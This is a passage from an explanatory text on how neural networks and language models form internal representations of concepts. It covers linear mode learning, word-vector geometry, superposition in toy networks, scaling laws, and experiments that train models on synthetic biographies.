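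Not every set of things gets a mode. Saxe and colleagues consider a category of $K_o$ items and $K_f$ properties hidden among $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties. Each of its properties holds with probability $p$ inside the category and $q$ elsewhere. They define the category's coherence as

$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

and show that the network doesn't learn the category at all if $C$ is 1 or less. Take 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with $p$ = 0.6 and $q$ = 0.2. A category of 40 items sharing 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it. A category of 30 items sharing 30 properties has 0.71 and disappears in the noise. Furry things would do well by this measure, because fur tends to come with warm blood, four legs and a tail. Blue things have little in common apart from being blue.

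These results assume small initial weights, small learning steps, squared error, and inputs that are uncorrelated and equally common, as when dog, cat, car and truck each have their own input unit. A transformer predicts from whole passages, whose words are strongly correlated, and "the" is far more common than "spaniel". It also has attention and non-linear neurons, and it trains on cross-entropy. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies this kind of analysis to a simplified model of next-token prediction. Its network learned all the modes at the same time when trained with a reweighted squared error, so the choice of loss can matter a great deal. Saxe and colleagues' idea that shared structure becomes a direction is therefore safer to apply to language models than their exact predictions about when each mode is learned.

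### The same process on real text

In ordinary text, the words that occur near "dog" play a similar role to the properties in the table. Karkada and colleagues show that word2vec learns from these words in much the same way.

They make two changes to word2vec. They replace its loss with a polynomial that is a good approximation while the dot products are small, and they choose how heavily to weight each pair of words so that the problem becomes solvable. Training then amounts to finding word vectors whose dot products are as close as possible, in squared error, to the entries of a matrix $M$:

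$$M_{ij} = \frac{P(i,j)-P(i)P(j)}{\tfrac12\big(P(i,j)+P(i)P(j)\big)}$$

When a pair is only slightly more or less common than chance, its entry in $M$ is nearly the same as its PMI. For "dog" and "bark", which occur together at 20 times the chance rate, the entry is 1.81 and the PMI is 3.0. The difference is greatest for words that never occur together, which have a PMI of minus infinity but an entry of −2. Fitting the PMI directly uses most of the vectors' capacity on pairs that hardly ever occur. Vectors fitted that way completed only 8.4% of the analogies, compared with 66.3% for vectors fitted to $M$.

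The matrix $M$ also splits into modes, and the strength of each follows the same S-shaped curve as in the network of Saxe and colleagues. The network learns the strongest patterns in word co-occurrence one after another until it has used all its dimensions, so with 200 dimensions it can learn at most 200 modes.

Karkada and colleagues trained both versions on two billion tokens of Wikipedia. In each, the words closest to the first mode were names such as Jones, Scott and David. Those closest to the second were about government, those closest to the third were about geography, and those closest to a later one were about warfare. By about the hundredth mode, the closest words no longer had an obvious theme. The themes are encyclopaedia topics and don't look much like the psychologists' lists of properties.

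More specific concepts are combinations of modes. For example, the difference between "went" and "going" lies mostly along a handful of strong modes, several of which concern history or change over time. "Has fur" is presumably a combination too. The first few modes make such a difference clearer, but later ones add more noise than signal. A trained network can therefore have a useful direction for fur even though training doesn't learn fur as a separate mode.

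The solution assumes the approximate loss, the special weighting, tiny initial weights, and training on the whole corpus in infinitely small steps. It also uses one vector per word instead of two. Karkada and colleagues found that ordinary word2vec behaved similarly, so these simplifications probably don't matter much for word2vec. A transformer differs more from the simplified model, because word2vec's vectors are like a transformer's embeddings without the later layers that adapt them to the context.

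### Kinds, months and places

If co-occurrence determines the vectors, regularities in co-occurrence should appear as shapes in how the vectors are arranged. One such regularity comes from kinds and their subkinds. WordNet, a database of English, records these as a tree, in which an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words closer together in this tree co-occur more often, and that the entries of $M$ fall roughly exponentially with distance in the tree.

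They then assume that co-occurrence depends only on distance in the tree. For regular trees, they prove that the strongest mode has the same sign for every word, the next separates the largest branches, and later ones separate smaller and smaller branches. For a tree of living things, they fitted an entry of $1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$ for words at distance $d$. Suppose the same curve held for "dog", "cat", "car" and "truck". Dog and cat are two steps apart, via "animal", and dog and car are four. With only these four words, the modes would have strengths of 2.16 for what all four share, 2.11 for animals against vehicles, and 1.80 each for dog against cat and car against truck. The table of properties gave the same order, but this calculation doesn't use a list of properties.

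Nava and Wyart found the predicted pattern in word2vec and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. They conclude that a model can arrange concepts in a hierarchy without any special mechanism for hierarchies. Their test leaves out words with several meanings in the chosen vocabulary. Like word2vec's vectors, Gemma's output vectors don't depend on context, so they are the part of a transformer where the theory was most likely to work.

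Months are a different case because they form a cycle. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, explains informally that nearby months appear in similar contexts, and that a model trained to capture such regularities efficiently arranges the months in a loop. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the loop mathematically.

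They assume that how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are. March and April then have the same entry in $M$ as October and November. Each row of the 12-by-12 matrix is the row above it shifted by one place, and the modes of any such matrix are sine and cosine waves. The slowest waves complete one cycle a year and come as a pair, so month number $n$ gets the coordinates

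$$\big(\cos(2\pi n/12),\ \sin(2\pi n/12)\big)$$

up to a common scale. December is at (1, 0), March at (0, 1), June at (−1, 0) and September at (0, −1), which puts the twelve months on a circle in the right order. Faster waves have smaller amplitudes and add ripples to it. The derivation also needs vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce $M$ in full.

Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve, and places form a bent map. Weighted sums of the coordinates can approximately recover the date or location. Binary properties, such as sex, produce the straight directions behind the analogies. One theory can therefore account for both straight and curved representations, with the shape depending on how the property varies in the text.

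The circle does not depend on the months occurring together. Karkada and colleagues removed all month-with-month entries from statistics for 25,000 words and computed vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the correct order (they left out "May", which is also a verb). They explain this by the effect of the time of year on many other words. For example, "ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. The seasonal modes grow stronger with the number of seasonal words, so removing 144 entries has little effect on them. Number words such as "one" and "two", which have no season, did not help reconstruct the circle.

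If this is right, the network represents the months as it does because a hidden variable, the season, influences a large part of the vocabulary. The same may be true of dogs and cats. Deleting every sentence that mentions both "dog" and "cat" would probably not stop a network from learning that both are animals, since "vet", "fur" and "paw" would still connect them.

Researchers have found such circles inside large language models too. The theory explains them only partly, because a transformer's vector for "May" changes with the sentence. When the prompt makes clear that "May" means the month, the arrangement becomes more circular from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover this. But they cite findings that language models learn which pairs of tokens go together before they learn more complicated patterns, so it is plausible that the later layers build on word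 statistics.

### Why next-token prediction favours directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, start from next-token prediction itself. They suppose that a set of yes-or-no concepts lies behind the text. The context settles some of these and leaves others open, and each complete set of answers corresponds to exactly one token. With "is it a dog or a cat?" and "is it young?", the four tokens are "dog", "puppy", "cat" and "kitten". The model turns the context $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, gives each token $y$ a vector $g(y)$, and computes probabilities with softmax:

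$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

A transformer's output step works the same way, so here the theory is realistic. When one compares two tokens, the sum in the denominator cancels:

$$\log\frac{\hat p(\text{puppy}\mid x)}{\hat p(\text{dog}\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(\text{puppy})-g(\text{dog})\big)$$

Suppose that in contexts that leave the age open, young animals are always a quarter as likely as adults, for dogs and cats alike. The log odds of "puppy" over "dog" and of "kitten" over "cat" are then both −1.39, so "puppy minus dog" and "kitten minus cat" have the same dot product with $f(x)$. If this holds for all such contexts, the two differences must agree in every direction that those contexts cover. Jiang and colleagues prove this for any number of concepts. But the proof requires the odds of "young" to be the same whatever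 else is true, as they would be if all the concepts were independent. Concepts in real text aren't independent. For example, "The farmer whistled for his ..." makes both an adult and a dog more likely.

Their second result does without this condition and relies on gradient descent. Some contexts settle the age, and then the tokens of the wrong age should have a probability of zero. Softmax can only approach zero, so the loss keeps falling as the dot products grow. Write $v$ for "puppy minus dog", $w_1$ for the vector of a context that demands a young animal, and $w_0$ for one that demands an adult. The relevant part of the loss is

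$$L = \exp(-w_1\cdot v) + \exp(w_0\cdot v)$$

Suppose $w_1$ is fixed at (1, 0) and $w_0$ at (−1, 0). Suppose also that "puppy minus dog" starts at (0, −0.3) and "kitten minus cat" at (0, 0.5), so the two point in opposite directions. Gradient descent increases the first coordinate of both and leaves the second unchanged. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way. It is 0.73 when these two reach (1, −0.3) and (1, 0.5), and 0.99 when they reach (5, −0.3) and (5, 0.5). Jiang and colleagues prove that it approaches 1 as training continues indefinitely. If the context vectors also change during training, they line up with the same direction, provided that all the vectors start perpendicular and equally long.

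In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosines were between 0.97 and 1.00. Jiang and colleagues also examined LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta. Differences involving the same concept pointed in similar directions, and those for unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular. The alignment was weaker than in the simulations, which they attribute partly to the complexity of language and to concepts that may need more than one dimension.

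Several of the assumptions fail for a real model. English has both "dog" and "hound" for much the same set of answers, and "bark" has two unrelated meanings. If every combination of answers needed its own token, a vocabulary of 100,000 would be enough for only 16 concepts. Jiang and colleagues found that directions still formed in simulations with some combinations missing, so the result may not depend on having them all. The proof also lets each context vector move freely, whereas a transformer computes them all with the same weights. It covers only one part of the loss, and the rest could move the vectors in other directions. The argument gives a good reason to expect a direction for "young" at the output, but it is much weaker evidence about the middle layers, where the model doesn't yet compare tokens.

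More recent work suggests that the alignment should often stay incomplete. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, trained an image network on coloured shapes and measured whether the step from one shape to another was the same for different colours. The cosine didn't rise steadily, and it levelled off well below 1. To explain this, they solved a two-layer linear network with two yes-or-no properties, such as species and age. Besides a pattern for "young", the data can contain an interaction pattern, which puts puppies together with adult cats and adult dogs together with kittens. Let $\nu_x$ be the strength of the interaction relative to that of "young" in the inputs, and $\nu_y$ the same ratio in the outputs the network has to produce. The cosine ends at

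$$\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

If either ratio is zero, the result is 1, the perfect alignment of the earlier theories. With 0.5 for the inputs and 0.1 for the outputs, it is 0.63. The solution assumes squared error, a particular symmetry in the data, and an output layer that is always optimal, so the number won't apply to a transformer, but the reason behind it might. Text about puppies differs from text about dogs partly in ways that have no counterpart for kittens and cats, such as house-training, and a network that predicts both kinds of text well has to represent those differences too.

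## Toy networks: storing more features than there are dimensions

The linear networks in the previous section can learn at most one mode per dimension. Under the same limit, a language model with 4,096 dimensions at each position could represent at most 4,096 features there, which isn't many for a model that has to predict text on almost any subject. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues showed that one simple non-linear step lets a network exceed this limit. They used networks small enough that one can draw every feature's direction on paper.

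### The experiment

The researchers invented the features, so they knew exactly what there was to represent. Each input is a list of $n$ numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. High sparsity is realistic. Most text isn't about dogs, for example, so an "is about a dog" feature would be zero nearly everywhere.

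The network squeezes the list $x$ into a smaller number of dimensions, $m$, and then reconstructs it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The matrix $W$ has one column per feature, $W_i$, which is that feature's direction. As in the earlier worked example, the activation $h$ is the sum of these directions scaled by their strengths, and multiplying by $W^\top$ reads every feature with a dot product. The bias $b$ adds a constant to each reading, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. Training lowers the loss

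$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. In a language model, an important feature would be one that improves many predictions.

Without the ReLU, the network represents the $m$ most important features and drops the others, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, five features of differing importance in two dimensions gave these results:

| Sparsity | Features represented | Arrangement |
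|---|---|---|
| 0% | the two most important | perpendicular |
| 80% | the four most important | two pairs of opposites |
| 90% | all five | a pentagon |

The last two rows are cases of superposition. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) define features as being in superposition when each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's and some decoder can still recover all the features to a chosen accuracy. A network can have neurons that respond to several things without superposition, because rotating perpendicular features also produces such neurons. Researchers disagree about how far superposition explains these neurons.

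### Two features in one dimension

Opposite pairs are the easiest arrangement to understand. Let "dog" be +1 and "mortgage" be −1 on a single line. For a text about a dog, the activation is 1, so the reading is 1 for "dog" and −1 for "mortgage", and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0. For a text about a mortgage, the activation is −1 and the two readings are swapped. But a text about both has an activation of 0, the same as a text about neither.

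In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate when this is worthwhile. Each feature is independently active (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. A network that gives the whole line to "dog" and always reads "mortgage" as 0 has an expected squared error of $p$. A network that uses opposites gets both features wrong when both are active and makes no errors otherwise, so its expected squared error is $2p^2$, which is lower whenever $p$ is below one half. The two errors are 0.1 and 0.02 when $p$ = 0.1, and 0.01 and 0.0002 when $p$ = 0.01.

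The ReLU is essential here. Shi and colleagues show that even the best linear readout of the shared line explains only half the variance in each feature, no matter how rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature the network represents.

Elhage and colleagues trained many networks of this size, varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. Each network ignored that feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored the two features in opposite directions. The best arrangement switched abruptly among these three, and the researchers compare this switching to a phase change in physics.

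### The pentagon

For an input with only one feature, active at full strength, Elhage and colleagues split the loss into two parts:

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 + b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

When only one feature is active, the loss has two parts. One is the error in reading the active feature, which shrinks as the network represents more features. The other is interference, the false readings of inactive features. In a linear network, every overlap between features adds to the loss, and representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total. With a ReLU, negative overlaps add no loss for these inputs, and a negative bias can cancel small positive ones.

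The pentagon uses both effects. If the directions for "dog", "recipe", "mortgage", "football" and "poem" point to its corners in that order, neighbours are 72° apart, with a cosine of 0.309, and all other pairs are 144° apart, with a cosine of −0.809. If every direction had length one and there were no bias, a text about a dog would give a reading of 0.31 for both "recipe" and "poem". *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, points out that if two neighbours were active together, each would then have a reading of 1.31.

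Now let each direction have a squared length of 1.447 and each bias be −0.447. When only "dog" is active, with strength 1, the readings before the ReLU are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{dog:}\quad & 1.447 - 0.447 = 1\\
\text{recipe, poem:}\quad & 1.447\times 0.309 - 0.447 = 0\\
\text{mortgage, football:}\quad & 1.447\times(-0.809) - 0.447 = -1.62
\end{aligned}
$$

The ReLU turns −1.62 into 0, so "dog" reads exactly 1 and everything else reads 0. Five features fit into two dimensions without error, as long as they appear one at a time. The result is different when two are active:

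| Active | dog | recipe | mortgage | football | poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog, recipe | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog, mortgage | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the reading for "dog" is 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.17, which becomes 0, and the same happens to "mortgage". "Recipe" lies between them and picks up 0.447 from each, so its reading after the bias is 0.45. For a text about a dog and a mortgage, the network would therefore output a weak "recipe" and miss both features that are present.

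Such errors are tolerable only if they are rare. If each feature is active 10% of the time, about a fifth of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one, compared with one in fifty if each is active 1% of the time, so the pentagon appears only at high sparsity.

The numbers above are exact only at full strength. A dog of strength 0.5 would come out as 0.28, because the bias subtracts the same amount from weak and strong features. The training data contains all strengths from 0 to 1, so a somewhat smaller bias gives a lower average error, even though it lets a little interference through.

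No arrangement of five features in two dimensions can avoid overlap. For $d$ directions of length one in $m$ dimensions, the squared dot products of all ordered pairs of distinct directions add up to at least $d(d-m)/m$, which is 7.5 in this case. The pentagon reaches this minimum, and about 87% of its total comes from negative dot products, which cause no error when only one feature is active.

In a larger network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature occupied:

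$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length one. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, a feature in an opposite pair scores 1/2, and a feature at a corner of a pentagon scores 2/5. The scores clustered at a few such fractions, which correspond to triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. Gradient descent has trouble moving from one shape to another, so for their two-dimensional drawings the researchers trained each network several times and kept the best result. They think the regular geometry may be partly specific to their toy networks.

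The overlaps may also contribute to the adversarial examples discussed earlier. An adversary can disturb the reading for one feature by slightly changing many others that overlap with it. The toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks as superposition formed. Elhage and colleagues hesitate to conclude that superposition causes adversarial examples in practice, since other explanations exist.

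### Why large networks have so much room

A space with thousands of dimensions has much more room for extra features than a plane does. In 4,096 dimensions, only 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more fit if small overlaps are acceptable.

To see why, let every coordinate of a direction be +1/64 or −1/64, chosen by tossing a coin. The direction then has length one. The dot product of two such directions is a sum of 4,096 terms, each either +1/4,096 or −1/4,096. Most of the positive terms cancel negative ones, so the sum is typically around 1/64, or 0.016, in size. In $m$ dimensions, the typical overlap is $1/\sqrt{m}$.

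Larger overlaps are rare. A standard bound on coin tosses puts the chance of a dot product beyond ±0.1 at less than three in a billion, so one could draw about 28,000 random directions before expecting any pair to overlap by more than 0.1. Doubling the number of dimensions to 8,192 squares that number, to about 780 million. The number of nearly perpendicular directions thus grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and a careful arrangement can fit more of them than random draws.

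Even when there is room for all the directions, interference adds up as more features become active. If 100 unrelated features are active at strength 1, each changes the reading for "dog" by about 0.016, up or down, and together they typically change it by about 0.16. With 1,000 active features, the typical change is about 0.5, which makes the reading unreliable.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied how wide a network has to be under these conditions. They trained the same kind of toy network on 10,000 features, with an average of 50 active at a time. All features were equally common and equally important. Narrow networks still divided them into two groups, representing one and dropping the other. Wider networks represented more features, and above a critical width they represented them all. If $E$ is the average number of active features and $n$ the total,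 the critical width grows in proportion to

$$E\,\log\frac{n}{E}$$

For their network this expression is 265, before multiplying by a constant of order one. Doubling the total number of features to 20,000 raises it by only 13%, while doubling the number active at a time to 100 raises it by 74%. The expression therefore depends much more on how many features a text activates at once than on how many the network represents overall. When some features are rarer than others, a network represents the rarest last, so it could well have a direction for "dog" before it has one for "otterhound".

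### Features that occur together

The calculations so far treat features as independent, but some features, such as an animal's fur, ears and eyes in an image, tend to occur together. Elhage and colleagues imitated this with bundles of features that are always active at the same time. When there was enough room, the network made the features within a bundle perpendicular and let features from different bundles overlap, since features interfere only when they are active together. With less room, it placed the features in a bundle side by side. With even less, it merged two of them into one direction representing their sum. Features that never occurred together ended up pointing in opposite directions.

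In a real network, "barks" and "wags its tail" might therefore have separate directions, neighbouring directions or a single shared direction, depending on how much capacity the network needs for the rest of the text.

Prieto and colleagues replaced the invented bundles with correlations from real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the", and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. The network had to compress and reconstruct these lists with the same formula as before. Each word's presence was a feature, so the researchers knew what the features were.

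In this network, interference often helped. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. In real passages, which also contain the musicians' surnames and other related words, the reconstruction explained more than half of the variance. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of passages that mentioned "Beatles". Similarly, "December" contributed to the reading for "Christmas". When related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU kept the reading for "Beatles" at zero.

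A language model might similarly infer "furry" from a sentence about a spaniel, partly because the directions for "dog" and "animal" overlap with the direction for "furry". This would be a good guess based on which features usually occur together, but it could be wrong for a hairless dog.

These results seem to conflict with the perpendicular bundles reported in 2022. The number of dimensions explains part of the difference. With 200 dimensions, words on similar subjects formed clear clusters, and with 800 the clusters were weaker. Clear clusters returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step. Suppressing interference requires a direction of about length one for each word, so 10,000 words need a total squared length of about 10,000. An arrangement that relies entirely on correlations in 200 dimensions needs only about 200,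 so weight decay favours it. Language models also have a limited number of dimensions and are often trained with weight decay, so one would expect related features to lie near each other in them as well.

The months of the year formed a circle in this network too, consistent with the theory described earlier. In a smaller test with twelve artificial features that followed a yearly cycle, the circle appeared when the network had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, the network arranged the features in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own dimension. This result suggests that a circle can be a way to save dimensions. A circle can also form because a task requires it, as when a network needs the sine and cosine of an angle to do modular arithmetic. Prieto and colleagues found a similar case in a network that had to give the compass direction from one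 American city to another. The network learned a map, although every pair of cities occurred together equally often.

### Width and the scaling laws

As language models get larger, their prediction loss falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition is part of the reason.

They used a version of the 2022 network in which some features are more common than others, and controlled the amount of superposition by adjusting the weight decay. In weak superposition, the network represents only the most common features, and the loss comes from those it leaves out. The loss then follows a power law only if the feature frequencies in the data do. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss falls roughly as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$.

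In strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. Feature directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the width. The loss depends on the squares of these overlaps, so it falls as $1/m$. This held for many frequency distributions, though the loss fell faster when a few features were much more common than the rest. Guo and colleagues later found that the $1/m$ rule applies only above the critical width.

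To compare this with language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as its direction. They examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between tokens fell roughly as $1/m$. They then fitted the models' losses with

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{a}} + L_0$$

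where $L_0$ is a part that width doesn't reduce, including the unpredictability of language itself. The exponent $a$ came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results on Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. At 0.91, doubling the width removes 47% of the part that depends on width, compared with 50% under the toy rule.

The close agreement doesn't identify the cause. Wider models are usually also deeper, and the argument works only if the loss due to limited depth shrinks at a similar rate. Liu and colleagues assume this but haven't measured it. They also cite an earlier theory that predicts the same $1/m$ rule from averaging out noise, although they think it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary. It is also unclear why language models should be in strong superposition, since the toy networks reached it most reliably when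 the researchers reversed the weight decay and pushed every direction towards length one.

### What the toy networks leave open

Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from toy networks. One reason is that their main network only has to store features and reproduce them, while a language model computes new features from old ones. They also trained a toy network to compute the absolute values of its inputs, and it did so in superposition. But Shi and colleagues report theoretical results in which computing with many features takes a much wider network than storing them.

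A more basic difference is that the toy features are given in advance, and their directions are the columns of $W$, which researchers can read directly after training. For a language model, as Shi and colleagues explain, researchers first have to guess which properties the model represents and then estimate a direction for each. Sparse autoencoders, covered in a later section, automate the guessing, but they rely on the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions. Treating tokens as features avoids the guesswork only because the vocabulary is a known list, but the token "dog" isn't the same as the property of being about a dog.

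In the earlier example of adult dogs, puppies, adult cats and kittens, whether there is superposition depends on which features we list. Species and age have perpendicular directions, so there is no superposition if those are the features. If we instead count the four animals as the features, adult dogs are opposite kittens and puppies are opposite adult cats, which is the same arrangement that the toy network learned at 80% sparsity.

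## Models trained on known data: what the text must contain for a feature to form

The toy networks received their features as lists of numbers, but a language model has to learn them from text. A large model trains on trillions of tokens, too many for anyone to read. Some researchers therefore write the training text themselves, so they know every fact in it and how often it appears. Others use a model whose training text is public and count how often particular words occur together.

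### Biographies of people who don't exist

A model that correctly says where Abraham Lincoln was born may have learned the fact from biographies, or it may have seen the same question and answer during training. To tell these cases apart, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people. Each had a unique name and a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The employer determined a sixth attribute, the city where the person worked. A program turned these attributes into six-sentence biographies, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. One person, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, spent her early years in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

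The researchers trained a small transformer with 124 million weights on these biographies alone. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked it the same six questions about the other half. Its training had included those people's biographies but no questions about them.

All the versions of the training text in this table contain the same facts:

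| Biographies per person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| one, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| one, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| five, reworded, fixed order | 41% |
| five, same wording, random orders | 70% |
| five, reworded, random orders | 96.6% |

The model trained on one fixed-order biography per person had memorised the text. It predicted the first token of each attribute in a biography correctly more than 99% of the time, but it answered almost no questions about the same facts correctly. A model with 682 million weights also failed to answer these questions after being trained on every biography 1,350 times.

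### Where the model keeps a fact

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers, which could also adjust the embeddings slightly, to read the attributes from the model's last layer at six places in each biography. With one fixed-order biography per person, the classifier for the employer was right about 2% of the time, which is close to guessing, at every place before the one just ahead of the employer's name. There it was almost always right. With five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the classifiers could read all six attributes almost perfectly at the earliest place, when the model had seen the person's name but none of the attributes. The results were similar when the input was only the name, and the classifiers' accuracy then closely matched the share of questions the model could answer.

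The fixed order can explain this. The 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities make about 13 million combinations for 100,000 people, so by the time the model reaches the employer, the birth date and city are enough to identify nearly everyone. The model can therefore predict "Meta" from "October 2, 1996" and "Princeton" without linking it to Anya. A question about her employer contains her name but not her birth date, so the model can't use what it learned. When the order varies, the employer sometimes comes straight after the name, and the model has to predict it from the name alone. This explanation also fits the one partial success with fixed-order biographies, in which the model correctly answered 33% of the questions about birth dates, which always came first in the biographies.

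Limited capacity doesn't explain the failure. A later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), estimates that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, which would be 248 million bits for the small model. The names and attributes of 100,000 people take up fewer than 8 million bits.

Both models can recite that Anya works for Meta, but researchers can read "works for Meta" from the activation at her name only in the model trained on varied text. Similarly, if every text about dogs were a copy of one encyclopaedia entry, a model might learn that "fur" comes after "a domesticated mammal with four legs and" without representing furriness at the word "dog".

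The training task also matters. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a similar network to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, and it did poorly on birth cities even with varied text. They argue that this is because a hidden "Bellevue" is easier to predict from the neighbouring "WA", its state's abbreviation, than from the person's name.

However, only some of the people need five biographies. When the researchers added another 100,000 people with five reworded and reordered biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about only these new people, accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The text about the original people hadn't changed. Adding general English text instead didn't help. The model had apparently learned to store facts of this type at the name, and did so even for people with only one biography. In the same way, plentiful text about dogs and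 cats might help a model link "has fur" to an animal it has rarely read about.

### The plateau before recall

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues used similar biographies to follow learning from the start. They tested the model on each person's facts with sentence templates it had never seen used for that person, so memorising the wording did not help.

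Zucchet and colleagues' model first learned which answers were common overall. If there are 200 equally common birth cities, for example, a model that has learned the list but nothing about individuals has a loss of ln 200, or about 5.3, when it predicts the city. Their model quickly reached the equivalent loss for its own data and then stopped improving. It began to link people to their own attributes only after this plateau, which lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.

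Early in training, when the model was about to predict an attribute, it paid much less attention to the person's name than to the words that indicate what type of answer comes next, such as "was born in". Attention to the name then increased throughout the plateau. To test whether this mattered, the researchers trained models from scratch but replaced their attention patterns with those of a partly trained model. Models given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training made learning slower than patterns from an untrained model did.

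Zucchet and colleagues attribute this to how gradient descent assigns corrections. If the model predicts the wrong city, training can improve what it computes at the name only to the extent that attention connects the name to the position where the model predicts the city. Until that connection forms, most of the correction goes to words unrelated to the answer. Similarly, a model can't learn that dogs bark from "The dog began to bark" unless something connects the prediction of "bark" to the word "dog".

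Real text mentions some people and animals far more often than others. The researchers imitated this by making the frequency of the $i$-th most common person proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. The plateau was shortest when $\alpha$ was between 0.6 and 0.8. With 10,000 people and an exponent of 0.7, the most common person would appear in 2% of the biographies, 200 times an equal share, and the rarest would get about a third of an equal share. Seeing a few people many times helps the model form the right attention pattern, which it can then use for everyone, but it leaves fewer biographies of the rare people to learn from. Training on a small group first and then on everyone worked better than any fixed distribution the researchers compared it with.

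As soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in the training text. So a classifier may be able to read an employer from the activation at a name even if the training text never said where that person worked.

Facts about invented people are also unusual because, except for the city where someone works, they can't be inferred from anything else in the text. You can't work out Anya's birthday from her university, for example. The properties of animals, by contrast, are correlated, as in the table that Saxe and colleagues analysed, so a model could infer that an unfamiliar animal has fur if it gives milk. Features such as "has fur" may therefore need less text than these experiments suggest.

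### One map for a whole relation

Researchers who study real text can't rewrite it for every experiment, so they need a way to measure how a finished model represents many facts of the same type. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Miles Davis", "plays the instrument" and "trumpet". Let $s$ be the vector at the subject's last token in some middle layer, and let $o$ be the final vector from which the model predicts the object. The layers in between compute $o$ from $s$ in a complicated way, $o = F(s)$. But close to any one subject $s_0$, the function is nearly linear:

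$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + J\,(s - s_0)$$

The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, records how much each number in $o$ changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues computed it for eight subjects and averaged the results to get a single map for the relation:

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

Here $W$ is the average Jacobian, $b$ is a constant vector, and $\beta$ compensates for $W$'s tendency to underestimate the size of the change.

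For an example with animals, take the relation "has a covering of" and the earlier activation for "dog", (2, 1.5, 1), whose entries are the strengths of "animal", "furry" and "barks". If we combine the map with the output step that scores words, it might look like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\text{score of “fur”}\\ \text{score of “scales”}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&-1&0\end{pmatrix}s + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

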